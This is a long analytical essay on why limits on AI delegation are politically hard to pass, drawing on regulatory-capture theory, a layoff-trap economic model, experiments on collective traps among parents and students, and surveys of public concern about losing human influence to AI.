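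A limit on AI delegation would be entrepreneurial politics if the cost fell mostly on AI providers, because everyone would keep a little more influence while a few companies lost a lot of business. Such a law needs a *political entrepreneur*, someone who takes on the work of organizing people with a scattered interest in order to win votes, office or reputation, or to advance a cause. For example, a senator might hold hearings on automated benefit decisions to attract attention that helps at the next election. *The Political Analyst's Toolkit* lists delay among the tactics for this kind of politics. Delay would be especially useful to companies that sell AI, because employers can keep replacing staff while legislators argue.

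But users would share the cost with providers. Suppose a law required a human adjuster to review every insurance claim. Insurers would have to hire people, customers would wait longer for their money, and premiums might rise. To that extent the politics would be majoritarian, and the law's chances would depend on whether most people thought the review was worth the wait. Users might oppose it without having been misled by an industry campaign.

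The design of a limit on AI delegation affects who will fight it. A ban on one product made by three companies gives each of them a strong reason to lobby against it. A small tax on all business use of AI would spread the cost, so each firm would have less reason to fight it, but millions of customers and employees would have a reason to complain.

### When the favor is no rule at all

Stigler explained why industries obtain regulation, but AI companies often want less of it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized some goals too heavily over others. They identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research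 in ten.

Blocking a law may also be easier than getting one passed, because a single obstacle can be enough to stop a bill. But competitors can freely enter an unregulated market, so some established firms may prefer rules that are harder for newcomers to meet.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes how a few large companies could shape the rules. The first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political power. If a rival appears with a better approach to AI, the established companies can lobby for technical standards that favor their own approach. Later companies, expecting this, may copy the established approach instead of trying something new. Callander derives this from the companies' incentives and does not show that any AI company has done it.

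Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that if large companies tend to shape the laws that govern them, new laws on AI will tend to protect large companies. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which courts can apply to new technology case by case. This would help someone an AI system had defrauded, but it would do little for people who had each lost a small amount of influence, because none of them could point to an injury that a court would recognize.

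Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also argues against a central regulator, partly on grounds of political economy. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer to meet a higher standard of care. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the systems. That protection would be a concentrated benefit, so developers would have a reason to keep the standards low. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and whether the public got a fair exchange would depend on how strong those safeguards were.

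### An industry that grows while regulators learn

Callander also explains why resistance might come too late. Regulators often cannot tell what harm a new technology will do until people use it widely. Meanwhile, the industry that sells it grows and gains more power to prevent regulation, so officials may be unable to pass a rule by the time they know which one they want.

Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning. It used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

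Wealth is only one of the four sources of political power that Callander lists. The others are the number of votes in an industry and its supply chain, the public's sympathy for it, and whether its voters live in places that matter under the electoral system. AI companies may be weaker on these. A company whose product replaces workers will not have many employees in every district to support it, and voters who fear for their jobs may not sympathize with it. But people who use its product every day could defend it.

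Callander suggests two ways to slow the growth of the industry's power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. Or they could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message, so that no single company has everything it needs to dominate politics. Both remedies require legislators to act while the industry is too weak to block them.

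### Does access change the rules?

AI companies clearly try to influence governments. It is harder to show that they succeed, because a government might have made the same choice anyway.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) attempted a systematic survey in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, hyping technology and disregarding existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a forum where researchers shared stories about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one.

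The count shows the range of tactics more reliably than how often each is used. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Two people labeled each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanism until they had discussed the article. Some of the mechanisms also fall outside capture as Stigler described it, such as when a company breaks a privacy law, which evades a rule without changing it.

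Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address how these tactics affect regulation, but they give examples in which influence and a favorable outcome occurred together. Companies took part in drafting the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, and each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Capture would produce this pattern, but a government that feared losing investment might also weaken its rules without any persuasion. In that case the industry would owe its success to its economic importance. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies.

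Political donations are just as hard to interpret. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. Musk also ran companies that made cars and rockets, so the sum is weak evidence of what AI regulation was worth to him, and even weaker evidence of what he got in return.

Public comments show more directly what companies ask for. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making it final. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators with evidence.

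In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

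These findings weaken the idea that companies capture regulators through the evidence in their comments, but they do not rule out other kinds of influence. A company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything, and it can speak to officials in private. Tran and colleagues also note that AI companies have a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the press.

The comments show how unequal participation can be even when anyone may take part. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments but set aside 10,452 because they were less than two pages long and unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of those. They also removed letters from mass campaigns, including nearly identical ones from people in the animation industry who objected to copyright exemptions for AI companies. Earlier research had found that such campaigns have little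 measurable influence on final rules. A form letter takes almost no effort to send, but officials may give it correspondingly little weight.

Researchers still dispute whether any comments change rules. In their review of the research, Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later studies with more data concluded that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more effect on final rules. But in a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to make the rule easier to defend in court. Large computational studies have found at best a weak association between what commenters request and what they get.

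Together, these studies support the claim that businesses can sometimes change the details of a rule, but they do not show that AI companies generally get the rules they want. They also provide little evidence about those companies' influence over whether a rule exists. Many of the proposals that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. If AI companies persuaded a government to leave delegation alone, their success would be missing from any study of finished rules. To find it, researchers would have to trace failed bills and learn who had met with the legislators beforehand.

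## Why firms and users delegate even when they would accept a common limit

AI delegation can spread without any lobbying, because each firm or user can gain by delegating even when widespread delegation leaves them all worse off. They might accept a limit that applied to everyone, though none of them would hold back alone.

In a *collective trap*, each person or firm uses a product because others do, though many would prefer that everyone used it less or not at all. Economists have modeled a similar problem among companies that replace workers with AI, and have looked for traps in experiments with parents and college students.

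### Firms that lay off each other's customers

People who lose their jobs spend less. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), firms that fully understand this still automate more than is good for their own profits.

The model has *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to give to AI, and every automated task eliminates one worker's job. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits.

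Suppose the wage is $100. The firm then saves $70 on each automated task. Call this saving *s*. The laid-off worker is $70 poorer and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the firms together lose $35 in sales. Call this loss *ℓ*:

*ℓ* = (share of income spent in the sector) × (share of lost pay not replaced) × wage = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

The firms split the sector's revenue equally. If there are seven of them and a layoff cuts the sector's sales by $35, the firm that lays off the worker loses only $5, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

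Automation gets harder as it proceeds, because firms start with the easiest tasks. In the model, the cost of fitting AI into the next task is *k* times the share already automated. If *k* is $100, the next task costs $35 to convert once the firm has automated 35% of its work, and $65 once it has automated 65%. A firm stops when this cost uses up the saving minus its own part of the lost sales:

rate chosen by competing firms = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = ($70 − $5)/$100 = 65%

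If the seven firms chose a rate together to maximize their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales:

joint optimum = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* = ($70 − $35)/$100 = 35%

As the number of firms grows, each one bears less of the loss, and the competitive rate approaches 70%, twice the joint optimum. A monopolist would stop at 35% without any agreement, because it would bear the whole loss. The joint optimum gives no weight to workers' pay, so a government that also cared about workers would want even less automation.

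The table shows how much profit one of the seven firms gains or loses per original job, compared with a sector that uses no AI.

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.13 | −$2.88 |
| This firm automates 65% | +$10.63 | +$1.63 |

Whatever its rivals do, a firm earns $4.50 more per job by automating 65% than by automating at the level that maximizes the firms' joint profit. But if all seven firms automate 65%, each gains $1.63 per job instead of the $6.13 it would gain at the joint optimum. Workers' income per original job, including what they recover after a layoff, falls from $100 to $54.50, compared with $75.50 at the joint optimum. In a sector with a very large number of firms, automating 70% would leave profits where they were before anyone used AI.

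This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but all do worse if everyone refuses. Warning the firms about lost customers would change nothing, because firms in the model already know about the loss.

Firms can even end up poorer than they started. Suppose AI costs $70 per task and nothing to install, and replacing a worker saves $30 but destroys $35 of sales across all the firms. Together, the firms would do best to automate nothing. But a firm that replaces a worker saves the full $30 and bears only $5 of the lost sales, so they all automate everything and lose $5 per job.

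Better AI doesn't remove the problem. If AI becomes cheaper, the competitive rate of automation and the joint optimum rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. If AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, the gap widens, because each firm automates further, hoping to take customers from rivals who are doing the same.

### Why promises fail and a tax works

Suppose four of the seven firms agree to hold back. They count the $20 of sales that the four of them lose and automate 50%, while the other three stay at 65%. The members now gain $2.75 per job, up from $1.63, but the outsiders gain $4.63 without giving anything up. A member that left would gain $3.13, even after the remaining three relaxed their limit, so each member does better by free riding on the agreement than by staying in it. Only an agreement among all seven would lower automation to 35%, and every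 member would have a reason to break it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons to doubt agreements to limit automation. Firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated. Automation is also expensive to undo, so retaliating against a firm that breaks the agreement cannot restore the earlier situation. These obstacles are most convincing in an industry with many firms. Firms in the model choose only once, but a few real companies that watched each other for years might sustain some restraint, as Olson thought small groups sometimes could.

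A tax changes what each firm wants to do. The right amount in the seven-firm illustration is $30 per automated task, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals:

tax per automated task = *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*) = $35 × 6/7 = $30

A firm that pays the tax gains $70 − $30 − $5 = $35 from automating another task, before conversion costs, so it stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others.

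Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this tax with five other policies and find that none of the five fully corrects the problem. A tax on profits fails because a firm that keeps 60% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A universal basic income supports spending, but by the same amount however much a firm automates. Even if firms had to give all their profits to workers as shareholders, they would still automate 61%. Retraining helps more directly, because workers who find new jobs keep spending, and it would close the gap if laid-off workers recovered all their pay.

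Firms might still oppose the tax. In the illustration, each would pay $10.50 per original job, and its profit would be $4.38 lower than before AI, compared with $1.63 higher without the tax. Firms would earn more with the tax than without it only if the government returned more than $6 of every $10.50. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a full refund would give firms the highest profit they could reach together, but they consider it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers. The more of it goes to workers, the less reason firms have to support the tax.

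The paper's policy comparison does not include a legal cap of 35%, which would have the same effect on identical firms without taxing them. But real firms differ, and a cap would restrict a company that could automate cheaply as strictly as one that could not.

The companies that sell AI would lose under either policy. If the whole $30 cost of an automated task goes to an AI provider, cutting automation from 65% to 35% reduces the provider's sales from $19.50 to $10.50 per original job. The sellers are not players in the model, but they are the concentrated interest that Stigler's theory describes. They would spend heavily to prevent a common limit that their customers might accept.

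### Assumptions behind the layoff model

The result holds only if laid-off workers lose income they do not get back. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each layoff would increase spending, and firms would automate too little because rivals would receive most of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such moves are unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses.

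So far the layoffs look too small to test the theory. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them. Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16%, in relative terms, since late 2022. The venture capital firm a16z replied that the same researchers had found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They think the sign to look for is falling profits while firms lay off large numbers of people.

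The model also assumes that business owners spend none of their profits in the sector, on the grounds that rich people already buy all the ordinary goods they want and put extra income into luxuries or savings. If owners instead spent half their profits there, as workers do with their pay, each automated task would remove $35 of the worker's spending and add $35 of the owner's. The seven firms would still automate 61%, but only because the model treats conversion costs as money that nobody in the sector receives. The case for a tax is therefore weaker if owners, or the people who install AI systems, buy much the same things as everyone else.

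In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that a spiral of layoffs and falling demand would slow on its own, because when supply exceeds demand, prices fall and people buy more. He was criticizing a different scenario, published by Citrini Research, in which AI causes repeated rounds of layoffs. Prices do fall in the layoff model. Firms produce as much as before and sell it for whatever people can pay, so their revenue drops. But customers get the same goods for less money, so losses measured in dollars overstate the loss in living standards. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar point about AI that raises output.

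The firms in the model have no foreign competitors. If only one country taxed automation, it might drive automation abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those in climate policy. Governments would then face the same need to coordinate as the firms.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

Firms compete for profit, but people can feel pressure to use AI for other reasons. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) examines parents of 13- to 18-year-olds, who might worry both that AI would harm their children's learning and that their children would fall behind without it. The study has since been published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from ECONtribute, a German research group involved in the work.

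The two main experiments, in spring 2025, involved 1,992 parents recruited online. Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model for their teenager. For one in every hundred parents, the answer had a real outcome. The researchers drew a random sum of money and gave the parent the subscription if they had valued it above that sum, or the money if they had not. Parents had a reason to answer honestly, since someone who exaggerated could end up with the subscription when they would have preferred the money.

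Parents answered four times, assuming in turn that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers promised to apply the answer given for the percentage closest to the true one.

In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average valuation rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. It was about $11 higher in the highest-use scenario than in the lowest, an increase of more than 60%. Even then, the average was less than half the subscription's price, which means many of these parents would not have bought it at that price.

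The researchers also tested whether evidence of harm would reduce demand. All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about high school students who had used AI for learning and then scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Those parents came to expect AI to harm such skills, while the rest still expected it to help. Yet the average valuation was only 36 cents lower among parents who read the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

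The warning did change what parents wanted for all students. Among parents who had read it, 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI and that all students learned as they had before AI existed, compared with 44% of parents who had not read it.

The second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Canada and Britain, left out the message about benefits. Here the warning reduced the average valuation by $4.22, or nearly a fifth, and made parents less responsive to what other teenagers were doing. Evidence of harm can therefore reduce demand, but it had little effect in the first experiment, where parents had also just read about AI's benefits. The first experiment may be closer to ordinary life, in which schools and advertisers promote the technology while others warn against it.

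### Pressure or popularity?

Parents might value AI more when others use it simply because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, support for a ban should fall as use rises. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by asking 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was almost the same in both cases, though the sample was small enough that the test could have missed a shift of ten percentage points. Another experiment gave 674 parents a survey figure of either 40% or 80% for teenage use in their state, and found no significant difference in support for a ban or in how highly parents rated the AI product.

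The parents' explanations are more mixed. In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents wanted a ban even though their teenagers used AI. When the researchers asked why, the most common reason, given by about 20%, was the pressure to keep up. Others said they limited their children's use, allowed it only outside schoolwork or could not control it. Nearly a quarter stated an opinion about AI without explaining their choice. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the 20% as a lower bound, because short written answers measure motives imprecisely. But a parent who allows supervised use and would also support a ban is not necessarily in a trap.

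The samples also have limits. The parents were users of an online research platform, and only about half of those who took a test on the payment procedure passed it and went on to the main experiments. Respondents could also choose a ban in the survey without having to pay for it, campaign for it or explain it to a teenager who objected.

### What students would pay to lose TikTok

In an experiment, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured in dollars how much college students wanted TikTok and Instagram to disappear. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* estimates what the platforms were worth to students, first when they were in general use and then compared with a campus without them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results for more than 1,000 American students.

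The researchers asked how much money students would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while their peers kept theirs. They asked again after telling students that others at their university would also get an offer to quit. Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students on campus at once. Some students would have needed payment to accept this, and others would have paid to make it happen. The answers had real financial stakes, as in the study of parents.

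| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If the student quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| If other students also get an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| If all participating students quit together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have everyone quit, including themselves. Answers to the first question alone would have suggested that the platforms made students better off.

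The difference arises because one student's use can make life worse for nonusers, who may miss jokes, plans and gossip. Including nonusers raises the average amount students would pay for a shared break to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wished a platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

A product can be popular without being a trap. Only 5% of the same students wanted to live in a world without Maps, a phone app with no social side.

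The evidence is less consistent for TikTok than the averages suggest. About 60% of its users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the shares were 46% and 57%. Perhaps some TikTok users wanted a four-week break rather than a permanent end. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organizes shared time away from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do.

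Together, the experiments show that people can want a product and also want to restrict it, but not how common this is across uses of AI. A teenager who does not use AI may fall behind classmates who do, but a person who plans a vacation without it is no worse off when others use it.

### When delegation makes AI worse

Delegation can also harm AI users by degrading the technology itself. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) modeled this possibility in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones.

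In the model, people work in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. Each person can do their part of the work, give it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but its output gets worse as more of the population relies on it. People gradually copy whatever has worked well for others.

In one numerical example from the research, each of two partners who does their own part puts in effort worth 2 and produces a benefit of 4.5, which the pair splits equally. If both do their own work, each receives 2.25 from their own contribution and 2.25 from their partner's, or 2.5 after subtracting effort. Using AI reduces the amount subtracted to 1.5. The first person to switch produces equally good output and ends up with 3, so others follow.

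As more people switch to AI, the quality of its output falls. In this example, switching stops when half the population uses AI, because everyone then receives 2.25 whether they use it or not, and nobody can do better by changing. That is less than the 2.5 everyone received before AI existed, even though each person who switched gained at the time.

The result depends on how fast quality declines. If it declines a fifth as fast, everyone ends up using AI and receives 2.6, more than before. If quality doesn't decline, AI never makes people worse off in this model. Baumann and colleagues prove that the harm is certain when people would have done the work anyway and the decline is steep enough that some of them keep doing it themselves.

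AI models have continued to improve since 2022 while machine-written text has spread across the internet, so any such decline has so far been too weak to outweigh other progress. Baumann and colleagues also assume that AI never does a task better than a person, which is no longer true of many tasks. Their model is better evidence that delegation can do harm even when it is sensible for each person or firm than that it is doing harm now.

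Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar problem that can arise even if AI does not get worse. Checking an AI system's answers takes time, and errors are often hard to see, so someone with a lot of work to get through may accept most answers without reading them. If many people do this, they weaken the standards of evidence on which everyone relies. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Unlike in the layoff model, Hila thinks communication and institutional rules can lead people to keep checking. An editor who sees the same writers every week can demand sources and stop publishing those who don't provide them. Firms that choose once and cannot observe each other have no comparable way to enforce a promise.

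### Use is not consent

The number of people who use AI is weak evidence of what the public would vote for, although AI companies can cite their millions of users as evidence that the public wants what they sell. In the first experiment, nearly half of the American parents wanted no student to use AI, even though their own children were using it.

Such parents may be consistent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent thinks their child would lose $30 worth of skills in later life by using AI, and $50 worth of grades and confidence by being the only child without it. The parent will allow AI because $30 is the smaller loss. The same parent would vote for a ban, because it would stop the other children from using AI too, and their child would then suffer neither loss.

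This also limits what consumer choice can achieve. People who dislike AI delegation are often told to stop using it, but a parent or company that stops alone loses the benefits of delegating without changing the wider problem. A political campaign can appeal to current users, including those who don't intend to stop until everyone does.

Rules on phones and social media offer some evidence that users will support limits. By early 2026, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, 34 American states and the District of Columbia restricted or banned phones in schools. Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts. However, these rules mostly restrict children rather than the adults who passed them. Those adults also had other motives, such as concern about mental health and disrupted lessons.

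Using a product doesn't show that someone objects to it, either. Even after reading about the harm to learning, 43% of parents in the first experiment did not want a ban. More than half of Instagram users put no negative value on its presence. Even a limit that most people favored would take something away from those who were content, so they would have reason to oppose it.

Wanting a limit also isn't enough to get one passed. People who want one keep using AI because of the trap, and Olson's theory explains why few of them campaign for a limit.

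### Jobs and grades are not influence

These studies support the first premise of the argument, that delegation can benefit each person or firm even when the overall effect is bad. They provide little evidence for the second, that delegation reduces people's influence, because none of them measured collective human influence. The harm in the layoff model is lost sales, the parents were thinking about schoolwork, and the students were worried about their social lives.

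If delegation does reduce the public's influence, firms have even less reason to hold back than the layoff model implies. In that model, each of seven firms bears a seventh of the lost sales, and a monopolist bears all of them. But a company's owners bear only their own small share of any loss of public influence, and they may gain political power from higher profits. A monopoly that stopped at 35% to protect its sales would have no similar reason to protect its former employees' influence as voters or taxpayers.

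Warning parents about loss of influence may not produce the same support for a ban. They had read about a specific, quantified harm to students like their own children, while loss of influence is harder to picture and falls on people as a group. Parents might still keep the product and support a limit, as they did when warned about test scores, or they might not care, but the experiments did not test this.

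### Delegation that harms nobody

Much delegation harms no one. When Swiss Re's software finds money its claims handlers had missed, the company gains without replacing anyone's judgment. In the model by Baumann and colleagues, AI always makes people better off when it does worthwhile work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing a meeting. Even at the joint optimum in the layoff illustration, AI does 35% of tasks, and under a ban, firms would lose the profit they could make on those tasks.

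The argument for a common limit therefore supports limiting particular uses or amounts. A rule that also covered harmless uses would lose their benefits and turn satisfied users against it. In research on school learning that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, students with unrestricted AI did worse when they lost access to it, but an AI tutor that guided students through problems without simply giving them answers had little or no such effect. Some of the parents who wanted a ban might have preferred a rule that allowed such tutors, but the survey offered only a return to learning without AI.

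Harmless uses may be hard to separate from harmful ones in practice. Baumann and colleagues also modeled people who divide their time between routine tasks, where AI helps, and creative work, where widespread use makes everyone worse off. People who get into the habit of using AI for routine tasks may use it for creative work too. In the model, spending more time on routine tasks can then increase the total harm, even though AI helps with each of those tasks.

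## Whether people notice the loss of influence and can still act on it

People can resist a loss of influence only if they notice it while they can still make institutions respond. Olson's wheat farmers knew the price of wheat, and they could hold back a crop as easily one year as the next. People who lose influence through AI delegation may not notice it, and by the time they do, they may have less to bargain with.

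### An agency without its officials

A loss can be diffuse in four ways. It can fall on many people, be small for each of them, arrive late or be hard to trace to a cause. These properties don't always occur together. A war can badly harm everyone in a country, and smoking does its damage late but may kill the smoker.

Suppose an agency employs a thousand officials to decide who receives disability benefits, and replaces them with an AI system and ten managers. The officials did more than process claims. If a minister had told them to stop paying people who were legally entitled to the money, some might have refused or told a reporter. Suppose each would have done so with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the thousand would have acted is

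1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

With only the ten managers, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The public has lost a protection, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

That protection covered anyone who might ever become disabled, so most of the country loses it. But the same decision also harms smaller groups. A thousand officials lose their jobs, and they know one another and may have a union. If the software makes mistakes, the people it wrongly refuses lose their income. Either group might fight the change for its own reasons and save the protection for everyone else.

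Before a minister gives such an order, the expected loss is also small for most people. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a minister gives the order and nobody stops it, and a one-in-fifty chance that a particular person is on benefits at the time. If being cut off costs $10,000, that person's expected loss is 20 cents a year. For someone already on benefits it is $10 a year, but anyone who is cut off loses the full $10,000.

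The agency saves the salaries in the first year, but the order may come ten years later or never. The government can boast of its savings at the next election. A different government may be in office when people need the protection, and by then the officials will have found other work.

Tracing the loss may be the hardest part. Claimants would see that their payments had stopped, and they could blame the minister or the software. But they couldn't point to the official who would have refused, because there is no record of a refusal that never happened. Many would not know that the agency used AI. Say's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that only 18% of people in Britain were aware of the use of AI for welfare benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars and 90% for facial recognition in policing. The survey itself, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do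 people feel about AI* (2025), notes that the media cover police facial recognition well, while systems that assess benefit claims are discussed less in public.

Each property calls for a different remedy. If the agency had to disclose its use of AI, claimants could more easily trace their treatment to AI, but most people would still have only 20 cents at stake. Even people who know what has happened may fail to act together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that automated welfare decisions can leave citizens resigned or resisting in scattered ways, while the state treats their activism as a disruption.

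In April 2026 the American government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Sanders and Schneier call this a massive transfer of decisions from humans to machines. The total alone does not establish that, because it includes planned uses and does not show how many officials can still object.

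### Counting who decides

RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) that losing influence could feel like convenience or relief rather than a loss, because decisions seem to get easier.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to track the loss of influence, using an idea from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, and it is *minimal* if it needs every member to do so. On a panel of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

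Suppose AI systems take two of the five seats. The three remaining people can still settle any question without the AI systems, but only if all three agree. If AI systems take a third seat, they can outvote the people every time. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the size and membership of minimal coalitions, as well as the distribution of decisive coalitions. In the worst case, a single minimal coalition settles every question.

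People can lose their place in these coalitions when an organization removes them from the decision, as the benefits agency does with its officials, or gives AI systems a say alongside them. Moon and Boudreaux also describe a subtler route, which they call agenda control, in which people still make every choice but AI determines which options they see. Counting the humans in a coalition would not reveal this loss of influence. For example, if the agency's software offers a manager three ways to cut spending and omits the option of not cutting it, the manager may never consider that option.

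Boudreaux suggests watching simpler signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. The override rate is ambiguous, because people overrule a system less both when they stop checking it and when it makes fewer mistakes. So far nobody has used these measures to show how much influence the public has lost.

### How people rank the loss of control

People may worry about losing control to AI even if they haven't noticed a specific instance of it. How highly they rank that worry depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

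Americans who see high risks in AI cite control over it more often than job loss. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group to give their main reason in their own words, 27% cited the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% the effect on accurate information, and 17% people's ability to control AI. Only 9% named job loss, according to New Space Economy (2025). Those who cited control make up only about one in ten American adults.

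Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned a survey in late 2025 that asked 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, while 56% worried about "cognitive dependency" (becoming unable to think for oneself) and 52% about misinformation. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports that a rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%. But someone could dismiss a rogue AI as science fiction and still think that companies and agencies were gradually shutting people out.

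In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. ranked 16 concerns by how much they worried participants in a smaller survey of 403 Americans from October 2025. The concern closest to a loss of collective human influence was "Ceding of More and More Control to AIs," described in the survey as people having less control over decisions and the future. It came seventh, behind AI used for authoritarian control (third), job losses (fourth) and the concentration of power (fifth). The scores below the top three were so close that the gap between fourth and seventh may mean little.

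The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters asked to choose between two worries lean toward economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. The choice is somewhat artificial, because young Americans in focus groups described in the same article worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers, which is a fear about both jobs and control.

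Support for human decision-making is much stronger when the question concerns a particular decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. Horton's *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports a late 2025 poll in which 41% of adults in Britain thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Neither result shows how much people would give up to keep humans in charge, or whether the issue would matter more to their vote than prices or health care.

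Many people also see AI as a bigger problem for society than for themselves. In Travis M.'s survey, 55% were highly concerned about its effect on society and 35% about its effect on their own lives. One would expect this gap if people recognized a loss but it seemed small for each of them.

Those who depend on AI most may be the least likely to object. Anthropic asked people how disruptive it would be if AI became unavailable the next day. Roughly a third of those who did not worry about cognitive dependency said it would be significantly disruptive, compared with about a fifth of those who did worry. Using AI may give people good reason to worry less, or people who already like technology may use it more. But if reliance itself makes people less watchful, concern about delegation will grow more slowly than delegation does.

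### When institutions can do without people

People have leverage over institutions that need their work, taxes and cooperation, because workers can strike and officials can refuse to comply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken all three sources of leverage at once.

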